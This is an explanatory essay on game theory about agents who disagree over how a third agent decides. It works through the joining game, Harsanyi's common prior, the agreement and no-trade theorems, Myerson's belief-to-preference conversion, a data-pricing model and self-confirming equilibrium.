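# Modelling agents that disagree about how another agent decides

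## What it means to disagree about how another agent decides

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several agents choose. An agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, has options and usually a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number according to how much the agent values it. To predict what agents will do, a theorist has to specify what each expects of the others. In *Networks of Influence Diagrams*, Gal and Pfeffer (2014) list the assumptions of the classical approach: all agents know the structure of the game, their beliefs about it are correct and consistent with one another, they reason about it in the same way, and each maximises its expected utility (its average utility over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). These assumptions rule out cases where two agents disagree about how a third makes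 its decisions.

### The joining game

Suppose A and B each decide whether to join a venture without seeing the other's choice. If both join, a third agent, C, sees this and then helps or blocks the venture. If either stays out, there is no venture.

| What happens | A gets | B gets | C gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both join, C helps | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Both join, C blocks | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| A or B stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

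C has published a rule under which it always helps. A and B have both read the rule. A is 90% sure that C follows it, while B is 90% sure that C maximises its own payoff, which would lead C to block, because helping reduces its payoff by 1. Each assigns the remaining 10% to the possibility that the other thinks more likely.

If B joins, A expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7 from joining. B's calculation is the same with help and block swapped, so B also expects 0.7 if A joins. Staying out gives each of them 0, so both join, and together they lose 1 whatever C does.

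Now let A and B share a single probability p that C helps. A expects p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, which is positive only if p is above 2/3. B expects −2p + (1 − p) = 1 − 3p, which is positive only if p is below 1/3. No shared view of C makes both of them strictly willing to join, because their expectations add up to −1 at every p. At a shared p of 0.9, A expects to gain 0.7, but B expects to lose 1.7.

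### Strategies, procedures and conjectures

A strategy (also called a policy or decision rule) is a complete plan that specifies an agent's action, or probabilities over its actions, for everything it might observe. A's strategy is either to join or to stay out. C's strategy specifies what C does once both have joined. A decision procedure is the process that produces the strategy. B believes C maximises expected utility, while A believes C follows a fixed rule, a procedure that does not respond to what others are expected to do. Gal and Pfeffer call an agent that plays this way an automaton.

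An observer can read another agent's strategy directly from a fixed rule, but if the agent is a maximiser, the observer has to solve the agent's decision problem to find its strategy. In *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2013), the observer represents that problem as an influence diagram, a graph of what the decision maker knows, can do and wants, and computes the best choice at each decision. The observer can also use the solution to infer unobserved facts from the actions it has seen. For C, the computation is just a comparison of 0 with −1, and since 0 is larger, C blocks.

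Different procedures can lead to the same strategy. If helping raised C's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it by 1, B would predict help as confidently as A does, and would stay out. The two would still disagree about why C helps, but their behaviour would not show the disagreement until C's payoffs changed.

An agent's conjecture is its probability distribution over the other agents' strategies. The term comes from *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995). Aumann and Brandenburger point out that with three or more players, different players may hold different conjectures about the same player. They also interpret a mixed strategy, which spreads probability over several actions, as other players' uncertainty about a definite choice. In the older interpretation, the player chooses at random, as if by tossing a coin. On Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation,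 the joining game has two mixed strategies for C, one in which C helps with probability 0.9 and one in which C helps with probability 0.1, and it is unclear which a theorist should use as C's strategy.

A best response is a strategy that maximises an agent's expected utility given what it believes the others will do. Joining is a best response for both A and B, each given its own conjecture. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per agent, in which each is a best response to the others. If A and B both joined with positive probability in an equilibrium, C would have to help with probability at least 2/3 for joining to be a best response for A, and at most 1/3 for it to be one for B. C's strategy cannot meet both conditions, so in every Nash equilibrium at least one of A and B stays out for certain. Aumann and Brandenburger observe that players who are rational, know their own payoffs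 and know one another's strategies must be in equilibrium. When both A and B join, at least one of those conditions has failed. If C is a maximiser, A did not know C's strategy. If C follows its rule, B did not know C's strategy, and C is also not rational in their sense, since helping lowers its utility by 1.

That observation requires only that each player know the others' strategies. Common knowledge also requires that everyone know that everyone knows them, and so on without end. According to Sierra Miranda and Studer (2025), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies*, most formal work on strategic reasoning assumes either that agents know nothing of each other's strategies or that all strategies are common knowledge. Their logic also handles cases in between. The modeller lists sequences of agents, where "ab" means that a knows b's strategy and "abc" means that a knows that b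 knows c's. In a position they analyse from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with imperfect information, player a can safely make a certain move only if a knows that b knows a's strategy, because b has to draw a conclusion from the move. In this logic, however, agents can only be informed of another agent's true strategy, so A and B could not both be certain of C's strategy and still disagree about it. Representing that disagreement requires beliefs, which can be false.

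A has a belief about C, a belief about B's belief about C, a belief about what B believes A believes, and so on. This endless sequence is A's belief hierarchy. John Harsanyi, the economist who founded the study of games with incomplete information in the 1960s, found a way to avoid writing it out. He gave each agent a type, which covers everything private to the agent, namely its payoffs and its beliefs about the other agents' types. Those types include beliefs too, so a short list of types can generate an endless hierarchy. In the joining game, let A and B have one type each and C have two, the rule-follower and the maximiser. A's type assigns probability 0.9 to the rule-follower, and B's type assigns it 0.1. Because B has only one type, A is certain of B's view, B is certain that A is certain of it, and so on. They disagree openly, and each thinks the other is mistaken. A common prior is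 one probability distribution from which every agent's beliefs follow by conditioning on its private information, and no common prior could produce this disagreement from this list of types. A modeller could hide the disagreement from A by adding a second type of B that shares A's opinion of C.

### What the disagreement is about

A and B can both be uncertain about C's procedure and still agree. If both put 0.5 on the rule, each expects to lose 0.5, and neither joins. They can also disagree without being uncertain. If A is certain of the rule and B of the maximiser, each expects to gain 1. The least-informed players in *Data as Commodity* (2025), a model of how to price information, are in this second position. They are wrongly certain that everybody has only the same basic data as they do. Players with a merely imprecise view would allow for the risk that someone better informed might exploit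 them, but these players see a fair game with zero expected gain and take part.

It also matters exactly what A and B disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) distinguishes uncertainty about what other players will do, what they are thinking, the structure of the game, and the moves made so far. Three versions of the joining game show why such distinctions matter for disagreement too.

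- The world. A and B agree that C maximises its payoff. A is 90% sure that a hidden subsidy makes helping worth 1 to C, and B is 90% sure that there is no subsidy and that helping costs C 1.
- C's beliefs. Both know that C maximises, that helping costs it 1 and that nobody punishes blocking. A is 90% sure that C wrongly fears a fine of 2 for blocking, while B is 90% sure that C knows better.
- C's procedure. This is the original game, where A expects C to follow its rule and B expects it to maximise.

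In every version, A's probability of help is 0.9 and B's is 0.1, so both join, and an observer who saw only that they had joined could not tell the versions apart. Now suppose someone openly offers C a payment of 3 for blocking. A subsidised C blocks, since 3 is more than 1, and so does a C that fears the fine, since 3 − 2 is more than −1. In the first two versions, A therefore stops expecting help and stays out. In the procedure version, A still expects help because an agent on a fixed rule ignores the offer, so A and B still join for opposite reasons. Checking C's accounts would settle the first disagreement, and checking what C has been told would settle the second, but neither would show whether C intends to keep its rule.

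For a single table of payoffs, the third kind can be treated as a case of the first. Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs, so a modeller could describe A's C as a maximiser that enjoys helping. The two descriptions differ once C can receive offers, such as the offer of 3. An agent that enjoys helping to some definite degree will block if offered enough, whereas an agent on a fixed rule will not block for any offer. The modeller can set the enjoyment above any possible offer, but the payoff function is then just the rule written as a number. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, researchers who follow Harsanyi conventionally assume that every player chooses optimally given its information, so that no player considers the possibility that another might choose irrationally. His formalism does not require this assumption,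 and work in epistemic game theory, which starts from what players believe about each other, drops it.

A and B are two observers who differ about a third agent, C. Disagreement can also involve only two agents, when one is wrong about the other. If B is removed and A alone decides whether to start the venture with C, A loses 2 when it expects help and C blocks. The disagreement is then between A's view of C and how C really decides. The running example in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) is of this sort. A human tests whether an AI system is truthful, while the system believes that it is being tested for dangerous capabilities. A modeller needs different information in the two cases. A's and B's conjectures are enough to predict that both join, and C's real procedure determines only which of them loses. When A is the only observer,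 the modeller must state how C really decides before anyone can call A mistaken. Foxabbott and colleagues allow that this "ground truth" may be no more than the modeller's own belief about the situation.

### The game as an influence diagram

*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) extended influence diagrams from one decision maker to several. A multi-agent influence diagram, or MAID, is a graph with three kinds of node and no cycles. Ovals are chance nodes, and each has a table that gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point into it. Rectangles are decisions and diamonds are utilities, each belonging to a particular agent. An arrow into an oval or a diamond means that its value depends on the node at the other end. An arrow into a rectangle is an information link, which means that the agent knows the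 value of the node at the other end when it decides.

The diagram for the joining game has three rectangles, which represent A's choice, B's choice and C's choice. Information links run from A's and B's choices to C's, because C sees who has joined, but no link runs between A's choice and B's. One oval represents C's procedure, which is either "rule" or "maximise", and a second represents what C does. If the procedure is "rule", C helps; otherwise, what C does matches C's choice. Three diamonds represent the payoffs, and each receives arrows from A's choice, B's choice and what C does.

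A plan for a decision gives a probability distribution over actions for each thing the agent may know, just as a chance node's table does for each combination of its parents' values. Once C's plan is fixed as "block if both join", C's rectangle can become an oval. When every rectangle has been replaced this way, the diagram is an ordinary Bayesian network, a graph that defines one joint probability distribution over all its variables. Each agent's expected utility is then the probability-weighted sum of the values in its diamonds.

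Koller and Milch also ask which decisions an agent needs to understand before it can make its own. One decision strategically relies on another if the best plan for the first can depend on the plan for the second. C's choice relies on neither A's nor B's, since C sees both before it acts. A's and B's choices both rely on C's. They also rely on each other, but only because joining alone changes nothing. An algorithm can use the diagram's arrows to find which decisions rely on which, then break a large game into smaller ones and solve them in turn. The diagram can be much smaller than the game tree, which branches at every move. If n landowners build one after another along a new road, and each looks only at the plots just to the north, the diagram grows linearly with n, while the tree grows exponentially. However, a naive diagram of a very lopsided tree can be larger than the tree.

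The oval for C's procedure has room for only one probability of "rule", but A would write 0.9 there and B would write 0.1. Foxabbott and colleagues say that modellers usually assume that the diagram describes reality and that this is common knowledge. A modeller can represent both beliefs by drawing two copies of the oval and of what follows from it, with one copy feeding A's payoff and the other B's. Gal and Pfeffer prove that such constructions are always possible for the models they study, but they add that the finished graph does not distinguish the real world from an agent's model of it. If we read this graph as a description of the world and treat the two ovals as independent, the probability that C helps in A's copy while blocking in B's is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

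## Harsanyi's common prior and what it rules out

One oval with one probability table is enough for the joining game if A and B start from the same probabilities and differ only in what each has learned since. Most game theory with private information assumes such a common prior, an assumption that goes back to the method Harsanyi introduced for games whose rules the players do not fully know.

### From incomplete to imperfect information

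In a game of imperfect information, the players know the rules but have not seen every earlier move, as in poker, where nobody sees the others' cards. In a game of incomplete information, they are unsure of the rules themselves, such as another player's payoffs or options. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) thought that theorists had made little progress with incomplete information because it leads to an endless sequence of beliefs about beliefs. If n players each know only their own payoffs, every player needs n − 1 expectations about the others' payoffs, (n − 1)² expectations about those expectations, and so on.

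Harsanyi's solution was to convert a game of incomplete information into an equivalent game of imperfect information. In one of his examples, two firms compete on price, and neither firm knows its rival's costs or how much the rival knows about the firm's own costs. The conversion takes four steps.

1. Add chance moves before the firms act. For each firm, one chance move sets its costs and finances, and another sets how much it learns about its rival.
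2. Define each firm's type as the outcome of its own two chance moves.
3. Specify one probability distribution over all combinations of types, and assume that both firms know it. Harsanyi called this the basic probability distribution, and most later writers call it the common prior.
4. Let each firm observe its own type, work out the probability of each possible rival by conditioning, and set its price.

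A firm that does not know its rival's costs is now like a poker player who has not seen an opponent's hand. A strategy in the new game gives a price for each type the firm might have, and a theorist can look for a Nash equilibrium in the usual way. The prior determines what each type believes about the rival's type, so the theorist does not have to write out beliefs about beliefs.

The method depends on a consistency condition. Write tᵢ for agent i's type, t₋ᵢ for the types of everyone else, and pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) for the probability that i assigns to those types when its own type is tᵢ. Beliefs are consistent if there is a single distribution P over complete lists of types such that, for every agent i and every type tᵢ with positive probability,

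pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) = P(tᵢ, t₋ᵢ) / P(tᵢ).

Here P(tᵢ) is the total probability of all lists in which i has type tᵢ. The P on the right has no subscript for the agent, so agents' beliefs can differ only because they have different information.

The joining game, in which A and B decide whether to enter a venture that C will then help or block, meets this condition if we change where the beliefs come from. Suppose C is equally likely to be a rule-follower, which helps, or a maximiser, which blocks. A and B each receive a private report of C's type. Each report is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent. If A's report is "rule-follower" and B's is "maximiser", A assigns probability 0.9 to C helping and B assigns 0.1, as in the original game. But A would now have held B's belief if it had received B's report, whereas in the original game both had read the same rule and drawn different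 conclusions from it.

Harsanyi extended his theory to beliefs that fail the condition, and he also considered that some beliefs may only appear to fail it. For example, a modeller who didn't know about the reports would see 0.9 against 0.1 and conclude that A and B had no common prior. Adding the reports to their types would restore the common prior.

### Agreement and speculative trade

In 1976, Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have a common prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal.

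To prove this, let H be the set of situations compatible with everything that is common knowledge, and suppose that A's probability for the event is a throughout H. H divides into pieces, one for each thing A might have observed. The prior gives the event probability a within each piece. The event's prior probability within H is a weighted average of these, so it is also a. If B's probability is b throughout H, dividing H by what B might have observed shows in the same way that the event's prior probability within H is b. Therefore a equals b.

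The private reports let A and B hold different beliefs only while they keep those beliefs private. If A announces 0.9 and B announces 0.1, each can work out the other's report. The two reports cancel out, so both agents move to 0.5 and neither wants to join.

They do not need to talk. Suppose A plans to join if its report points to the rule, and B plans to join if its report points to the maximiser. A's choice matters only if B joins, and B joins only when its report contradicts A's. C is then equally likely to help or block, so A's expected loss from any venture that goes ahead is 0.5. A calculated a gain of 0.7 from its own report alone, but it should have treated B's willingness to join as evidence that the report might be wrong.

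Better reports would not lead A and B to both join if they share a common prior. When both join, their payoffs add up to −1, whether C helps or blocks. Under a common prior, the gains they expect before receiving any information therefore add up to minus the probability that both join. Each can guarantee 0 by staying out, so neither expects less than 0 in equilibrium, and the probability that both join must be zero.

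Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved the best-known result of this kind in 1982. If traders have a common prior and have already made every exchange that suits their needs, new private information gives them no reason to trade again, because an offer to bet is evidence that the other side knows something. *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1996) describes a result by Stephen Morris (1994) that also covers the converse. A common prior exists exactly when no trade is commonly known to be favourable to all. The original joining game has such trades. For example, A would pay B 0.5 for a ticket worth 1 if C helps, and each would expect to gain 0.4.

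### When conjectures form an equilibrium

Aumann and Brandenburger asked what players must know for their conjectures to form a Nash equilibrium. With two players, it is enough that each knows the payoffs, knows that the other is rational, and knows the other's conjecture. The players do not need a common prior. If the second player thinks the first might take some action, that action must be a best response to the first player's conjecture, because the second knows the first player's payoffs and conjecture and knows that the first is rational. The same argument works with the players swapped, so the two conjectures, read as mixed strategies, are best responses to each other.

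This knowledge has to be mutual, meaning that each player has it, but neither needs to know that the other does. The result still does not cover an agent that is wrong about how its counterpart reasons, because a player that mistakes a maximiser for a follower of a fixed rule does not know that the other is rational.

With three or more players, Aumann and Brandenburger assume a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures, along with mutual knowledge of payoffs and rationality. Under these conditions, the other players all hold the same conjecture about any given player, and these shared conjectures form a Nash equilibrium. The extra conditions do more than make A and B agree about C. Aumann and Brandenburger point out that even if we assumed that agreement, conditions similar to those for two players would not be enough for a Nash equilibrium.

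The difficulty is that a conjecture about two other players can treat their actions as correlated, which the probabilities for each player separately do not show. Suppose X and Y each write down heads or tails, and each gets the same payoff whatever happens. Z can bet that they match, winning 1 if they do and losing 2 if they do not. Z thinks X and Y are so alike that they will certainly match, with heads and tails equally likely, so Z expects to gain 1 and bets. X and Y each think the other is equally likely to write either word, and both are sure that Z will bet. Everyone therefore agrees on the probabilities for each player separately. But if X and Y choose independently, they match only half the time, and Z loses 0.5 on average by betting. Betting is then not a best response, so these strategies are not a Nash equilibrium.

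All three conjectures in this example could be common knowledge, but not if the players also had a common prior. If Z's belief came from a shared prior, then once X decided to write heads, X would be sure that Y was writing heads too. X's conjecture would depend on X's choice, so Z could not know the conjecture without knowing the choice. More generally, when a player's conjecture is common knowledge, it does not depend on what that player is about to do. Under a common prior, one player's action then carries no information about the others' actions, so the actions are independent.

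Aumann and Brandenburger say that the result no longer follows if any of these conditions is dropped or weakened much. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary for equilibrium, since players can also reach one by accident.

### The case for a common prior

The Harsanyi doctrine is economists' name for the view that differences in belief should come only from differences in information. Suppose two equally rational agents have exactly the same information, but one assigns an event probability 0.9 and the other 0.1. At least one of them has gone beyond the evidence, and neither has a reason to assume that it was the other. An agent that keeps its own number anyway seems to favour it merely because it is its own. The doctrine holds different people to a standard that, as Bonanno and Nehring note, hardly anyone disputes for one person at different times. If someone with a perfect memory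 changes their mind between Monday and Friday, we expect them to have learned something in between.

The other main defence is that a common prior constrains the modeller, who could otherwise explain almost anything the players do by choosing a suitable prior for each of them. *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* (Hédoin, 2016) describes this worry and Aumann's response to it. In 1987, Aumann showed that if players have a common prior and are rational in every possible situation, their play follows a correlated equilibrium, which is a probability distribution over combinations of actions in which each player, told only its own part of the combination, does best by playing that part.

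Hédoin illustrates this with a game in which two players each choose to yield or fight. If both yield, each gets 4. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both fight, each gets 0. One correlated equilibrium gives probability 1/3 to every combination except both fighting. A player told to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or fight, and so expects 2.5 from either yielding or fighting. A player told to fight knows that the other will yield, and gets 5 by fighting instead of 4 by yielding.

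Under a common prior, the probability of a double fight is at most 1/3. A player gains 1 by fighting if the other yields and loses 1 if the other fights, so it is willing to fight only if the prior makes fighting alone at least as likely as a double fight. This holds for both players, so each of the two outcomes in which one player fights alone must be at least as likely as a double fight. Free priors impose no such limit, so data that would refute the common-prior model would not refute the free-prior model. Both players could fight every time, each certain that the other was about to yield, or both could yield every time, each certain that the other was about to fight.

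### Personal probabilities and the missing earlier stage

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Stephen Morris asked why economists let people have different utilities but not different priors. Economists usually take their account of rational belief from Leonard Savage, whose theorem, as Hédoin explains, derives an agent's utilities and probabilities together from the same choices. Savage's axioms require each agent's probabilities to be coherent, but they allow one agent to assign an event a probability of 0.9 and another to assign it 0.1. The claim that rational agents with the same information must agree therefore needs a further premise, that any body of evidence supports only one probability for an event.

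Morris's comparison also weakens the complaint that free priors can explain anything, because free utilities can explain nearly anything too. Economists handle that problem by looking for independent evidence of what people want, and they can do the same for beliefs. In the joining game, A's confidence rests on C's published rule and B's rests on C's payoffs. An observer could ask A and B about these reasons before either decided whether to join. Even with free priors, common knowledge of rationality excludes strategies that no reasonable conjecture would support, which is the idea behind rationalizability.

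A more basic objection is that it may be unclear what the assumption means. Before the cards are dealt in poker, all the players are in the same position, and a shared prior describes what they believe then. There was no such earlier stage for A and B, or for two firms that have always known their own costs. In a model of their beliefs, the situations other than the actual one are only a device for writing down what each thinks the other thinks. Faruk Gul argued in a 1998 comment on Aumann's work that, without an earlier stage, we do not know what accepting a common prior would mean.

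Gul used an example with two people, One and Two. One knows whether it is raining. Two does not, and assigns rain a probability of either 0.4 or 0.5. One does not know which, and considers both equally likely whatever the weather. All of this is common knowledge. No common prior could produce these beliefs. Under a common prior, One's beliefs would make Two's opinion independent of the weather, so Two would have to assign rain the same probability in both cases. Aumann's agreement theorem does not reveal this conflict, because there is no event about which One and Two openly disagree.

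Bonanno and Nehring found the disagreement in a gamble with the following payoffs.

| | Two's probability of rain is 0.4 | Two's probability of rain is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0 | 0.22 |
| No rain | 0.20 | 0.02 |

One knows which row is correct and averages across it, getting 0.11 in either row. Two knows which column is correct and uses its own probability of rain, getting 0.12 in either column. Both can work out both values, so they openly disagree about what the gamble is worth. If One sold it to Two for 0.115, each would expect to gain 0.005.

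They proved that, for two people, a gamble like this exists exactly when no common prior fits both people's beliefs. The assumption can therefore be understood without an imaginary earlier stage, as meaning that the two don't openly disagree about anything. For groups of three or more, they use a set of side bets that add up to zero and that everyone expects to profit from. They doubt that the absence of such bets amounts to agreement in the same natural sense.

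Even for two people, the result concerns a weak kind of common prior, which can give the actual situation a probability of zero. In another of Bonanno and Nehring's examples, one person knows that the economist's name is spelled "Harsanyi", while another is certain that it is "Harsaniy" and that everyone agrees. A prior that gives "Harsaniy" a probability of one satisfies the weak definition. To get a common prior that gives the actual situation a positive probability, they also assume that nobody is certain of anything false, and that this is common belief.

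Agents can therefore lack a common prior in the strong sense in two ways. They may openly disagree, as A and B do about C, or someone may be certain of something false without any open disagreement. Bonanno and Nehring's answer to Gul makes the common prior assumption intelligible, but no more plausible for agents who have formed their views of C separately. In *Rationality and Knowledge in Game Theory*, Dekel and Gul (1997) say they are dissatisfied with attempts to justify Nash equilibrium from what players know, partly because of their concerns about the common prior.

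Consistent beliefs are also mathematically rare. Michael Maschler, Eilon Solan and Shmuel Zamir state in their textbook *Game Theory* (2013) that they have measure zero among belief spaces, so beliefs picked at random would almost never be consistent. For example, when two agents have two types each, it takes four numbers to describe their beliefs, one for each type's belief about the other agent. A common prior assigns probabilities to the four combinations of types, but these must add up to 1, so only three can be chosen freely. Consistent beliefs therefore form a three-dimensional surface in a four-dimensional space, and such a surface has zero volume in that space. With three types each, beliefs need twelve numbers and a common prior supplies eight.

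How much this matters depends on how the agents formed their beliefs. If they started with the same probabilities and conditioned on what they saw, their beliefs will lie on the surface, however thin it is. If they formed their beliefs separately, those beliefs would lie on it only by coincidence.

### Turning a difference in belief into a difference in preference

Roger Myerson showed in *Game Theory: Analysis of Conflict* (1991) that a modeller can always convert a finite game with inconsistent beliefs into an equivalent game with consistent ones. This works because expected utility depends only on the product of probability and utility, so if we change an agent's probabilities, we can change its utilities to compensate.

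Give every combination of types the same prior probability. Let Kᵢ be the number of possible combinations of the other agents' types, and let uᵢ(a, t) be agent i's utility when the agents take actions a and have types t. Then replace the old utility with

ûᵢ(a, t) = Kᵢ × pᵢ(t₋ᵢ | tᵢ) × uᵢ(a, t).

Under the new prior, i assigns each combination of the others' types a probability of 1/Kᵢ. This cancels the Kᵢ in the formula and leaves the original expected utility. Every type ranks its strategies as before, so the game has the same equilibria.

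In the joining game, C has two types, so K is 2 for both A and B. The table shows their payoffs when both join.

| | C follows the rule and helps | C maximises and blocks |
|---|---|---|
| A's original payoff | 1 | −2 |
| A's original belief | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A's new payoff | 1.8 | −0.4 |
| B's original payoff | −2 | 1 |
| B's original belief | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| B's new payoff | −0.4 | 1.8 |

In the new game, A and B agree that C is equally likely to be either type. Each still expects 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = 0.7 from joining, so both still join. This does not contradict the no-trade result, because the conversion has changed their joint payoff. A and B lost 1 between them in the original game, but now they gain 1.4 whatever C does. The conversion has also replaced their opposite beliefs with different preferences, so A now seems to care much more about what happens if C follows its rule than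 about what happens if it does not.

Decisions in this game alone cannot show which description of A is correct. Even evidence about C's type would not help, because it would affect both versions of A in the same way. An experimenter could tell the two apart by replacing C with a machine that publicly tosses a fair coin to decide whether to follow the rule or maximise. If A was only confident about C, it now assigns each option a probability of 0.5, expects to lose 0.5 and stays out. If A has the tastes in the table, it still expects a payoff of 0.7 and joins.

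The two descriptions also lead to different advice. If A and B have opposite beliefs, at least one of them is badly wrong about C, and an adviser who cares about both has a reason to stop them from joining. If they have different tastes, both are better off joining. Myerson's conversion lets a theorist compute equilibria with a common prior even when the agents do not have one, but the converted model no longer shows that they disagree about C.

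### A market that depends on false beliefs

*A Game-Theoretic Principle for Pricing Data as a Commodity* (Casaburi, Piccioli and Vivo, 2025) deliberately gives up consistency in its pricing model. At least three players each pay a fee of 1 to bet on heads or tails, and those who are right share the pot. If nobody is right, everyone gets their money back. All the players have seen a public record of past results. One also has a longer private record and may sell part of it to a second player. The rest are wrongly certain that everybody has only the public record.

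Suppose there are five players, the public record suggests a probability of 0.5 for heads, and the private record suggests 0.8. The four uninformed players bet on heads half the time, and the informed player always bets on heads. If heads comes up, the informed player's share of the pot exceeds the fee by 0.94 on average. If tails comes up, the informed player loses 0.94 on average. At a probability of 0.8 for heads, the informed player's expected gain is about 0.56 a round, and the other four each have an expected loss of about 0.14.

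If the uninformed players shared a prior with the informed one, they would expect to lose and have a reason to keep their money. Casaburi and colleagues say that the market keeps going because consistency fails. This failure also gives the private record its value, since the record is useful only if there are people to win money from.

The beliefs in this model fail in the second of Bonanno and Nehring's ways. The uninformed players do not openly disagree with anyone, because they don't know there is anyone to disagree with. There is even a common prior in the weak sense, which assigns probability one to the imaginary market where everyone has the public record and zero to the real market. Casaburi and colleagues call such cases "highly inconsistent" belief subspaces, a term they take from Zamir's *Bayesian Games* (2008).

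Without a common prior, the modellers have to specify the players' beliefs about each other's beliefs some other way. They assume that each player knows what the less-informed players know, and is certain that better-informed players know only what that player knows. They assume the same within the game each player imagines, and at every further level. In any chain such as "the seller believes that the buyer believes that the seller believes", the final estimate is therefore that of the least-informed player in the chain. If the seller's estimate is 0.8 and the less-informed buyer's is 0.65, the seller knows that the buyer thinks the seller's estimate is 0.65. The infinite hierarchy of beliefs can thus be described by one estimate per player and a ranking of the players by how well informed they are.

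The solution starts with the least-informed players, who play an equilibrium of the game they think they are in. The buyer takes their strategy as given and works out an equilibrium with an imaginary seller who has the same data as the buyer. The real seller predicts all of this and chooses a best response. Each player plays optimally in the game it perceives, but the strategies together need not be a Nash equilibrium of any single game.

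Casaburi and colleagues price the data by comparing the seller's and the buyer's utility before and after the sale, using the seller's estimate for both. The seller's loss sets the lowest acceptable price and the buyer's gain sets the highest. If the public estimate is 0.5, the seller's estimate is 0.4 and the buyer's estimate after the sale is 0.25, a deal is possible only with at least 12 players. In a smaller market, the seller loses more from the new competition than the buyer gains. In other cases, the seller would benefit from giving the data away, because the two informed players then bet on opposite results and never share the pot with each other.

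These results depend on the uninformed players never suspecting that a better-informed player is present. They assign that possibility zero probability, and Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability from zero. The model also has only one round, so they never see a run of losses that they would need to explain.

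## Three players, two of whom expect different things of the third

People who play the same game many times can correct false beliefs only about moves that somebody makes. In the joining game, A and B find out what C does as soon as both join, and whichever of them was wrong will stay out in future. In the game below, the third player moves only if one of the other two gives it the chance. Neither wants to, so those two can go on disagreeing about the third player however often they play.

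### A game in which the third player never moves

Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps devised the first game of this kind in 1988. This version comes from *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999). Player 1 either continues or hands the move to player 3. If player 1 continues, player 2 faces the same choice, and if player 2 also continues, the game ends. If either player hands over the move, player 3 plays left or right without knowing which of them did.

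| What happens | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Player 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Player 1 hands over, player 3 plays left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 1 hands over, player 3 plays right | 0 | 3 | x |
| Player 2 hands over, player 3 plays left | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Player 2 hands over, player 3 plays right | 0 | 3 | y |

Left is good for player 1 and right is good for player 2, regardless of which player handed player 3 the move. Only player 3's payoff from playing right depends on who handed over the move.

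Let r be the probability that player 3 would play right. If player 1 expects player 2 to continue, player 1 gets 1 by continuing and expects 3(1 − r) from handing over, so it continues only if r is at least 2/3. Player 2 gets 1 by continuing and expects 3r from handing over, so it continues only if r is at most 1/3. Both continue if player 1 expects player 3 to play right and player 2 expects player 3 to play left, but no single value of r meets both conditions.

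In a Nash equilibrium, players 1 and 2 respond to the same strategy of player 3, which has only one r because player 3 cannot tell who handed over the move. They therefore cannot both continue in a Nash equilibrium, whatever x and y are. Randomising does not change this. If player 2 continues with positive probability q, player 1 expects q + (1 − q) × 3(1 − r) from continuing, which is at least 3(1 − r) only if r is at least 2/3, as before.

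A and B had the same thresholds of 2/3 and 1/3 in the joining game. They acted because each expected C to do what that player itself wanted, whereas players 1 and 2 hold back because each expects player 3 to do what the other wants.

### Beliefs that play never contradicts

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) proposed a weaker condition than Nash equilibrium. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about every situation that play reaches. Players can hold false beliefs about off-path moves, which are choices in situations that play never reaches, and these false beliefs can differ between players.

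Both players continuing is a self-confirming equilibrium. Players 1 and 2 each correctly expect the other to continue. If player 3 would in fact play right, player 2 is wrong about player 3 and gets 1 a round when it could get 3. To find this out, player 2 would have to hand the move to player 3, which it expects to reduce its payoff from 1 to 0. If player 3 would play left, player 1 is in the same position. Every round ends the same way, so neither player gets new evidence about player 3.

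The definition is based on the idea that an equilibrium is where a learning process comes to rest. Fudenberg and Levine compare this process to the bandit problem, in which a gambler chooses among slot machines with unknown odds. A gambler who gives up on a machine after a few losses may never discover that it was the best one.

Self-confirming equilibrium still rules out a good deal. In the joining game, A and B cannot both keep joining, because C moves whenever both join. Speculative trade similarly fails because someone has to lose from it and will notice, according to *Learning and Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009). The no-trade result in the last section assumed that the traders had a common prior, whereas this one relies on their experience.

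### When the outcome is still a Nash outcome

If all players choose at the same time and then see what everyone did, there are no off-path moves, and self-confirming equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium.

With two players, beliefs can be false, but the outcome is always one that some Nash equilibrium would also produce. Suppose we remove player 2 from the game, so that player 1 either takes a payoff of 1 or hands the move to player 3. If player 1 expects player 3 to play right, it takes the 1. Even if that expectation is wrong, there is a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome in which player 3's strategy is to play right. This strategy is a best response because player 3 never has to carry it out. In general, we can construct such an equilibrium by replacing each player's off-path plans with what the other player expects. We therefore cannot conclude that two agents understand each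 other because they reach a Nash outcome. The construction fails in the full game because player 3's plan would have to match both player 1's expectation of right and player 2's expectation of left.

The replacement works again with three players if player 3 can see who handed over the move. Player 3 can then plan to play right if player 1 hands over and left if player 2 does, so that neither gains by handing over. A game has "observed deviators" if players can always tell who departed from the expected play. According to Fudenberg and Levine's 2009 review, self-confirming equilibria in such games lead to Nash outcomes if each player treats the others' choices as independent and there is one set of beliefs for each role in the game.

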